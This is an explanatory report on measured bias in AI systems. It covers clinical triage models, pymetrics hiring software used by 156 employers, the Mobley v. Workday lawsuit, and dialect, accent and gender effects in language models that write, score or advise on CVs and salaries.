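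Young and Matthews themselves found a bias against women in some models. They built written cases from the records of a Boston hospital, added invented first names and made a second version of each case with the opposite sex and a matching name. Five models rated 9,346 such pairs. In this table, the first two columns of figures are the published rates at which the two ratings differed, and the last two follow from the published ratios between the sexes:

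| Model | Ratings differed, with identity shown | Ratings differed, with name, age and sex removed | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

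DeepSeek's model rated the woman as the less urgent case more than twice as often as the man. Google's Gemini had a smaller bias in the same direction. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral's model had no significant bias, and Nvidia's Nemotron had a slight bias against men.

Young and Matthews treat a difference in more than 5% of pairs as evidence that a model is sensitive to gender, but random variation alone can exceed that threshold. In the second column, the name, age and sex are removed, so the two versions of a case are identical and any difference in ratings is random. Nemotron still rated them differently 63.5% of the time. The 43.8% of pairs it rated differently when those details were included therefore doesn't necessarily indicate gender bias, because its ratings are inconsistent even for identical patients.

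The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random changes should hurt women and men equally often. DeepSeek's changes did so once the identifying details were removed. With those details shown, the woman received the less urgent rating in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%, a difference of about 44 per 1,000 pairs.

### Does telling a model to be fair help?

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio of undertriaged women to undertriaged men from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's only from 2.15 to 2.12.

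Asking the models to reason step by step was worse. In Young and Matthews' tests, it made all five agree less with the nurses who had rated the real patients. Gemini's ratio became 1.00, meaning it treated men and women equally, but its ratings were nearly useless for both because they agreed with the nurses' hardly more than chance would predict. Lee and colleagues did find less bias when they asked their models to reason step by step, so the effect seems to vary between models.

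Removing the patient's name, age and sex nearly eliminated Gemini's differences while barely reducing its accuracy. The other models lost more accuracy, which is unsurprising because a symptom such as chest pain can suggest different conditions at 20 and at 70.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The researchers took 352 records of children in an emergency department, added one detail at a time, such as race, insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore such details. One model was too unstable to test for bias. The other nine changed their triage rating in between 5% and 41% of cases. Bigger models and models designed for medicine were not reliably better. Training a model on a hospital's own cases looks more promising.

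These rates overstate bias, partly because some of the details, such as arrival by ambulance, can be medically relevant, and partly because almost any extra sentence could change a rating. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, changed its rating for 15.9% of children when told they were white and 19.0% when told they were Black. Only the difference of about three percentage points could reflect race. Housing had a clearer effect. The model raised the urgency of 15.6% of cases when the child was homeless, but only 0.6% when the child had stable housing.

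After training on about 117,000 case descriptions rated by nurses, the same model changed its rating in 5% of cases, down from 16%. It still responded to new medical information, so it had not simply learned to ignore everything. But this test would not reveal a bias that the model had copied from the nurses if that bias depended on other parts of the record, such as a habit of taking certain complaints less seriously.

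### A test that found no significant bias

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public directly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Nature Medicine study, so they had no obvious reason to overlook bias.

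In a test of ChatGPT Health, patients' race and sex had no significant effect on triage, but the test was too small to settle the question. ChatGPT Health undertriaged, or rated as less urgent than they were, the cases of 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. In one case, a diabetic emergency with laboratory results, it undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, a difference that chance could easily produce.

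It did find that ChatGPT Health failed to send patients to the emergency department in 33 of 64 emergency cases. All 64 cases were versions of two illnesses, severe asthma and the diabetic emergency, and ChatGPT Health made no such errors in an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke. Even so, a patient of any race with worsening asthma would have had good reason to worry about its advice.

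It is hard to generalize from these studies about who loses from AI triage, because the direction and size of the bias differ between models. A hospital would need to test the model it plans to use, with the instructions it plans to give, and repeat identical cases to tell bias from randomness. Written cases also leave out much of what a nurse uses, such as whether the patient is pale, confused or struggling to walk. A nurse who can see the patient may correct a bad rating or, as in the crisis-line experiment, go along with it.

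### Dispatch and real patients

In emergency dispatch, software can also make errors when it turns a telephone call into text, which it must do before assessing the call. Speech recognition may work less well for some accents, which is a separate problem from models judging speakers by their accent. Suppose a system alerts the dispatcher when it recognises signs of a cardiac arrest. If it mishears the crucial words in 5% of calls in one accent and 20% in another, its miss rate is four times as high for the second group. Dispatchers who are listening may still catch these cases, unless they have come to treat a missing alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

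These numbers are invented. None of the studies described above tested a dispatch system in use or documented harm to a caller from one. A good test would compare the software's alerts on recorded emergency calls with what hospitals later found, and calculate the miss rate for each accent.

Bahamazava (2024), in *Modelling of Economic Implications of Bias in AI-Powered Health Emergency Response Systems*, addresses dispatch only in theory. The model gives each group a bias factor, which equals 1 if the AI system treats the group fairly and is higher if it does not. It also assumes that people's health improves when they get more emergency resources and worsens when help arrives later. Under these assumptions, groups with a high bias factor end up in worse health, but the model does not measure how biased any real system is. It could help estimate the cost of a bias once someone has measured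 one.

Real patients have used AI triage in primary care, where it helps decide who needs to see a doctor and how soon. Evaluations rarely consider dialect, limited English or patients who mix languages, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care*. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found only four eligible studies of such tools in real use. Between 81% and 97.6% of the triage decisions were safe, and no study reported a serious adverse event. But none compared safety or accuracy between social groups, although two had collected enough information to do so. One of those two compared patients' satisfaction by age and sex, but not triage accuracy.

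## Hiring software shared by 156 employers

Large employers often receive thousands of applications for a job, and many use software to decide which ones a person will read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of such software in real use at many employers. The software came from pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. The company's records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the 156 employers were large companies, in industries from finance to warehousing.

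The software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions the researchers could test. It also rejected some people everywhere they applied, and this happened more often than it would have if each decision had been independent. The evidence of adverse impact is strong, but it is less clear how many of the repeated rejections happened because employers shared a vendor.

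### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. The company stored measurements of how each person played and reused them if the person applied within 330 days for another position it screened.

For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which was higher if they played the games like the employees did. The software recommended only applicants who scored above 0.5.

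Suppose a bank's analysts tend to play cautiously in a game about risk. An applicant who takes big risks will score lower, whether or not caution makes anyone a better analyst. Even if the bank used only its best analysts as the examples, the model would still give higher scores to applicants who resemble people the bank had already hired.

On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position received 2,404 applications and staff could not have reviewed them all. This assumption is reasonable, but the researchers did not see whom employers interviewed or hired. Some employers also sorted applicants into three or five bands instead of two.

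### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Researchers from pymetrics had already published an analysis that pooled the results for all positions and found no differences large enough to attract scrutiny under US discrimination law. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar answer when they also pooled the positions. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), well above the four-fifths threshold.

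But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 420 of 600 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 0.98 |

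The finance job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures look almost perfectly fair because most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which was easier to get. Pooling can also show a gap that exists in neither job, if each job has the same selection rate for every racial group but most Black applicants apply for the more selective one.

To check that a gap was also statistically significant, as adverse impact requires, the researchers used this test:

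$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of each group that the software recommended, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the share recommended in the two groups combined. A $z$ of at least 1.96 counts as significant. For the invented finance job, $z$ is 0.20 / 0.041, or about 4.9.

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will pass this threshold by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions flagged. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against them, compared with 17.6% without the correction. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.32%).

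The test exaggerates gaps because it compares each group with whichever group did best for that position, and the best group may have been partly lucky. But this cannot explain most of the result. There were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, so luck should have affected the two groups about equally, yet only six of 748 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

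Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in eight of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only two of 64 sales positions. Adverse impact based on sex was much rarer, occurring against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.10%.

### Positions, applications and applicants

Bommasani and colleagues report several percentages that are easy to confuse:

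| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% (39,986) | 14.74% (115,317) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% (36,921) | 18.53% (105,118) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most recommended group in those positions | 11,513 | 29,320 |

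The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the positions with adverse impact received more applications. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect when a position has more applicants.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures correctly, but its full headline says that bias affected over 25% of Black applicants. The researchers' own summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), contains the same mistake, referring to 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants. The correct figures for applicants are 31% and 19%.

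These percentages don't measure how many people lost an opportunity because of a disparity, since many Black applicants to the affected positions were recommended and many of the rest would have missed out even without the disparity. The last row of the table gives a better idea of the loss. The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.45% of all applications by Black people in the analysis and 29% of their applications to the affected positions. In those positions, the software therefore recommended Black applicants 29 percentage points less often, on average, than the most recommended group.

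The gap was more widespread for some combinations of race and sex. Half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women, and 41% of Black men applied to at least one with adverse impact against Black men.

### Rejection by every employer

The software rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions from all four. To judge whether this is a lot, one needs to know how often it would happen if the four decisions were independent. If $s_j$ is the share of applicants that position $j$ recommends, the chance of rejection from all $k$ positions is then

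$$P(\text{rejected from all }k)=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If four positions each had a rejection rate of 41.8%, the average in the study, and the decisions were independent, 3.1% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all of them. With a rejection rate of 50%, the figure would be 6.3%. Bommasani and colleagues made this calculation with the actual rates for the positions each person had applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would predict, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

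Complete rejection was rarer among people who applied more often. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, which is only about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because 35,712 people submitted that many. About 84% of applicants applied only once.

The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, so an applicant to two companies sharing a model would get the same score from both. Few people applied to two such companies. Far more often, the companies used different models that relied on the same stored measurements from the games. An applicant who played badly on one day could therefore do badly with many employers for most of a year.

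### The comparison with 83,000 test applications

To test whether complete rejection is also unusually common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies and recorded which applications led to a callback. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor.

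The companies had received many slightly different CVs, so the reanalysis treated CVs as one applicant if they shared a name and other characteristics that the experiment varied, such as age group and membership of a political club. These are some of the results:

| Applications | Invented applicants | No callbacks expected if decisions were independent | No callbacks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
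| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The percentages are high because companies called back only about a quarter of applicants, whereas pymetrics recommended more than half. But the observed figures are close to the expected ones, and the differences, taken together, are no larger than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of complete rejections may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

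This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ. Some are weak candidates whom several employers would reject without sharing any software. Suppose that half of applicants are strong, with a 20% chance of rejection from each job, and half are weak, with a 64% chance. The average is 42%, almost the same as in the pymetrics data. If four employers each make their own decision, the share of applicants whom all four reject is

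$$\frac{0.20^4+0.64^4}{2}=8.5\%$$

That is nearly as high as the 10% in the study, although these employers share nothing. The study did not independently measure how good the applicants were, so it does not show how much of the excess came from real differences between them and how much from errors the models shared. A fairer comparison would follow real people applying to employers that use different vendors.

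At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939. Each of these applicants would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%. People who were rejected everywhere they applied might therefore have succeeded elsewhere.

Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also ran a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have meant that a recruiter received their application.

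Discrimination law may not help someone whom a vendor's models repeatedly reject for playing a game in an unusual way. If the way they play is unrelated to race, sex, age or disability, the rejections may be unfair but not discriminatory.

### What the data leave out

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, because some employers did not let pymetrics ask about it and some people chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some adverse impact, because they could not test positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race. It is plausible that they undercounted the positions and people affected, but less certain that their percentages are too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

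The data also cover much more than the United States. Only 16% of applicants listed it as their country, more than half listed none, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a consistent way to measure disparities, but American law may not apply to many of these positions.

Even in the United States, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a test by showing that it serves a business need, and the other side can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked equally well. The study cannot resolve either question, because it has no data on how well anyone did the job and the researchers did not know what other models pymetrics could have built.

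The paper also doesn't show that pymetrics made hiring more biased than before, because it doesn't compare these employers' decisions with the ones they would have made without the software. Yet according to the Stanford HAI summary, hiring tools "increase racial bias". Employers can discriminate without this software. Kline and his colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of the positions in their experiment, but that figure can't serve as a baseline because it measures something different.

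The data end in December 2022, before employers widely used language models to screen CVs. These models can respond to names and wording, which the pymetrics games never captured, so the results may not apply to them.

The vendor has a partial defence. It tried to remove bias from each model before use, and a study it paid for found that the seven models examined had been trained under limits on adverse impact. A model can pass such a check and still prove biased when applied to later applicants, as Amsterdam's welfare model did, though nobody has established whether that happened here. The company also gave its data to Bommasani and colleagues and had no power to veto their findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the results.

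If vendors conclude that openness only brings bad publicity, researchers may not get such data again. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They also want auditors to measure each position separately, which the official guidance for New York City's audit law does not appear to require.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software has lasted almost four years, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). The plaintiffs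 argue that Workday's AI reproduces old biases because the company trains it on information about employers' existing workforces.

Workday disputes this, telling HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could still have a disparate impact, as the pymetrics games did without any questions about race. Workday's stronger argument is that employers decide whether to turn on its AI features and whom to reject.

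One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. In 2024 the court allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Workday acts as an agent of the employers when its tools take part in screening. As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the court's reasoning could make Workday responsible for its own AI's recommendations, but not for filters that an employer chose. The maker of a spreadsheet, for example, is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40.

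The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case now rests mainly on disparate impact. In May 2025 she allowed people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 to join the age claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Her order applied a low standard of proof and served mainly to let people know about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

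Further rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the plaintiffs. In March the judge held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims, although two federal appeals courts have held that it does not cover applicants' claims of this kind. In June she allowed claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the tools penalised patterns linked to medical leave and treatment. She dismissed one of the race claims and a claim about Workday's own hiring, HR Dive reported.

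The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. According to Strydom, the court ruled that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are confidential because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which is stored in accounts that Workday may not freely access. Bommasani and colleagues could measure disparities because pymetrics voluntarily gave them this kind of data.

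In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the existing age group. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined that group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. The lack of an age analysis is a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case, but it does not settle whether the tools disadvantage older people.

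Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that many of the rejections had nothing to do with the AI. But a few applicants' experiences cannot show whether older people did relatively worse at employers that used the feature. That would require comparing older and younger applicants' success rates for similar jobs at both kinds of employer.

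Another dispute is whether a court can judge the software as a whole. Workday says the employer's role differs from job to job, while the 2025 order treated the AI's effect on people over 40 as a question common to everyone in the group. The pymetrics results give Workday's argument some support, because most positions showed no adverse impact while others had large gaps. However, pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees. Workday's argument would be weaker for a feature that worked the same way for every employer.

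The two cases may also overlap. Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's platform incorporated pymetrics assessments through a tool called Workday Assessment Connector. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The court will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027.

The plaintiffs in a separate California lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, do not need to prove discrimination. They allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified sources and ranked applicants by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case will test whether such scores fall under the federal law on consumer reports.

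## Language models that judge people by name, dialect and accent

Employers use language models to screen CVs, and applicants use them to write CVs and to ask what salary to request. Most of the evidence about bias in these uses comes from paired tests, whose results conflict on whether the models favour white or Black people and whether they favour men or women.

### Stereotypes that dialect brings out

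The best-known study found that models described Black people warmly when asked about them directly, but harshly judged speakers of African American English, a dialect that developed among the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Nature* published it that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

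Their method adapts an experiment from the 1960s in which people rated recordings of the same words in different accents. Hofmann and colleagues used pairs of short texts, many of them tweets. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt that asked what its speaker was like, without mentioning race, and compared how likely the model was to answer with each of a list of adjectives. For an adjective $w$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the comparison amounts to

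$$\text{association}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{dialect text }i)}{P(w\mid\text{standard text }i)}$$

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one. The ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41. Because this score is positive, the model associates the dialect with laziness. A word can score highly even if the model would rarely produce it.

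These were the adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with each prompt:

| | Asked about African Americans | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

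Hofmann and colleagues compared these lists with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes conducted between 1933 and 2012. The adjectives that the models produced in response to dialect were closest to those from 1933 and, on average, even more negative.

The researchers tested whether the models were reacting to informal or non-standard writing in general. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against deviations from standard English could explain the results. Individual features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to", each produced the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

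In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them of crimes more often. They sentenced defendants who had committed first-degree murder to death more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. The models had almost no information about each person except how they spoke. A real CV or case file contains much more, which could reduce the influence of dialect.

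### Newer tests of dialect and accent

Models from 2024 still show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) asked three later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, to rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard English. The models scored each text from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

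The models rated the dialect versions worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together. A model's rating of a single tweet can depend mostly on what the tweet says, but when it compares two tweets with the same meaning, little besides dialect distinguishes them. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more dialect bias than an auditor who tests one application at a time. However, the extra gap did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama, the third model.

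Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting the 2024 study, but in that study Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet as African American English. Both findings can be true, because a model can describe a group favourably and still treat the name of its dialect as a sign of bad writing.

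Dialect is also associated with both race and social prestige. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, a Dalhousie News article (2026), describes an experiment that tried to separate the two. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Standard Nigerian English should do well if models penalise only the less prestigious varieties, but badly if they penalise varieties associated with Black speakers.

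Ten models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing more than half a million scores. The models associated the dialects with different stereotypes. The three scenarios also tested whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer, similar to surveys in which people say whether they would accept someone as a colleague or as a relative.

Models that process speech can also respond to a speaker's accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of real speakers and found the most accent bias when the models gave advice and the least when the models reviewed job candidates. In one collection of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates. That collection had only 24 speakers, but a second collection showed the same pattern.

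*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found small accent effects. Models were about equally polite whatever the accent, but sometimes gave less helpful advice to speakers with certain accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness with an Eastern European accent than with a southern British one, while the gap between the best and worst accents for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14. When another language model picked the best and worst answers, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English. Some of the remaining gap could come from misheard words rather than prejudice. The speaker gets worse advice either way, but better speech recognition would fix only the mishearing.

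### CVs that one model writes and another scores

Applicants who ask a model to write their CV may be at a disadvantage before any employer sees it. In a study that Walsh describes for the University of California, ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 CVs. It presented women as 1.6 years younger than men on average, with less work experience. According to Stanford University (2025), it also rated older men as better qualified, even when the CVs started from the same information.

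Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan studied both the writing and screening of CVs in *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026. Elass (2024) had registered the plan two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which makes it harder to select only the striking results afterwards. Six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

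The models more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess whether each CV was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. An employer who deletes names from AI-written CVs would therefore still leave many clues to gender. The program's accuracy may be lower for CVs written by people.

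On average, the models scored men's and women's CVs almost equally. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School told SMC España in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. Pooling the pymetrics data hid adverse impact for a similar reason.

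The researchers traced the gap to two causes. Models sometimes gave the same CV a different score when only the stated gender changed. Their scores also depended on the wording that models had used when writing CVs for men and women. A woman could therefore lose points both when a model wrote her CV and when a model scored it.

In simulated hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women reached the shortlist 4.8 percentage points less often than men. That gap is more serious when fewer people are shortlisted. If half of the men reach the shortlist, the women's impact ratio is 0.452 / 0.50, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. If only 15% of the men do, the ratio is 0.102 / 0.15, or 0.68, which fails it.

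The models also recommended lower pay for women. When told an applicant's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach $186. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that Harvard and MIT researchers found similar differences by gender in salary advice across 86,000 AI responses. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) describes models that set lower salary targets for women.

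### Why studies disagree about who loses

Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models favoured names associated with white people. Black men fared worst, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Another team reports in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications.

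The largest recent study found a preference for Black candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on CVs for 177 American occupations. Each CV came in eight versions, which stated that the candidate was male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not. Each model had to choose between two candidates 70,800 times. Twenty of the models had been through the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The table compares their choices with responses from human employers, taken from a review of 169 experiments with invented applicants:

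| | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more | 4% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 9% more | 32% fewer |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 6% fewer | 41% fewer |

The percentages for the models make the effect on a single decision sound larger than it is. If two equally qualified candidates differ only in sex, a 13% advantage means the model chooses the woman about 53% of the time and the man 47%. The human figures also vary widely between experiments. In the 83,000 applications that Kline and his colleagues sent to large American companies, Black applicants' disadvantage was only about 9%.

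These results are only roughly comparable with those for human employers, who mostly inferred race from names and could reject everyone, whereas the models read a stated race and had to choose one candidate. Taken at face value, the results suggest that replacing a typical human screener with one of these models would help Black and disabled applicants. An advantage for women or Black candidates is still a bias, though, and American law also protects men and white people from discrimination.

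The type of task is one of several features of the tests that help explain the conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan used document retrieval, in which a model turns a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and ranks the CVs by similarity. A name shifts those numbers, and nobody asks the model to be fair or to make a decision. The other studies mostly asked chatbots for a score or a choice, so the chatbots' later training also affects their answers.

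A model that gives two CVs the same score shows no bias, but if it must choose between them, the candidates' gender or the order of the CVs can break the tie. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, swapped male and female names between pairs of CVs and found that their order also affected the choice. Researchers therefore have to randomise the order, as Wang and colleagues did, or they may mistake a preference for the first candidate for a preference for one sex.

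The way a prompt signals identity can reverse a result. When the Bocconi researchers used names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Wang and colleagues put gender, race and disability in a block of personal details next to the candidate's right to work. This layout resembles an equal-opportunities form and might prompt a model to behave as if someone were checking its fairness.

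Carrasco Farré thinks earlier studies contradicted one another because the gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations. This can explain only some of the disagreement. A study with many nursing jobs will find more bias against men than one about engineers, but Wang and colleagues also covered a large part of the American labour market, and every chatbot they tested favoured women overall, with a larger advantage in better-paid occupations. Differences between models are unlikely to be the whole reason either, since both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. The wording of the task and whether the model scores candidates or compares them probably matter as much.

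### What safety training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text from the internet and other sources, which contain a lot of prejudice. They then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A rater who sees an insulting description of Black people will mark it down, and the model becomes less likely to produce another.

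A rater who sees a model describe a tweet's writer as rude can't tell from that answer alone whether the model is biased. The description may be fair, and the rater never sees what the model would have written about the same message in standard English. Training can therefore remove open racism without doing much to reduce bias against dialect. Hofmann and colleagues argue that training also teaches models to conceal their racism. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that training changed only the answers raters could recognise as racist. Under either explanation, a developer who tests only direct questions about race will wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

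When a CV states someone's identity, further training to match human norms, often called alignment, can directly change the outcome. Wang and colleagues compared ten chatbots with their versions from before this training. After alignment, the advantage for women was 396% larger, the advantage for Black candidates 413% larger and the penalty for disabled candidates 152% larger. They conclude that alignment amplifies the role of identity.

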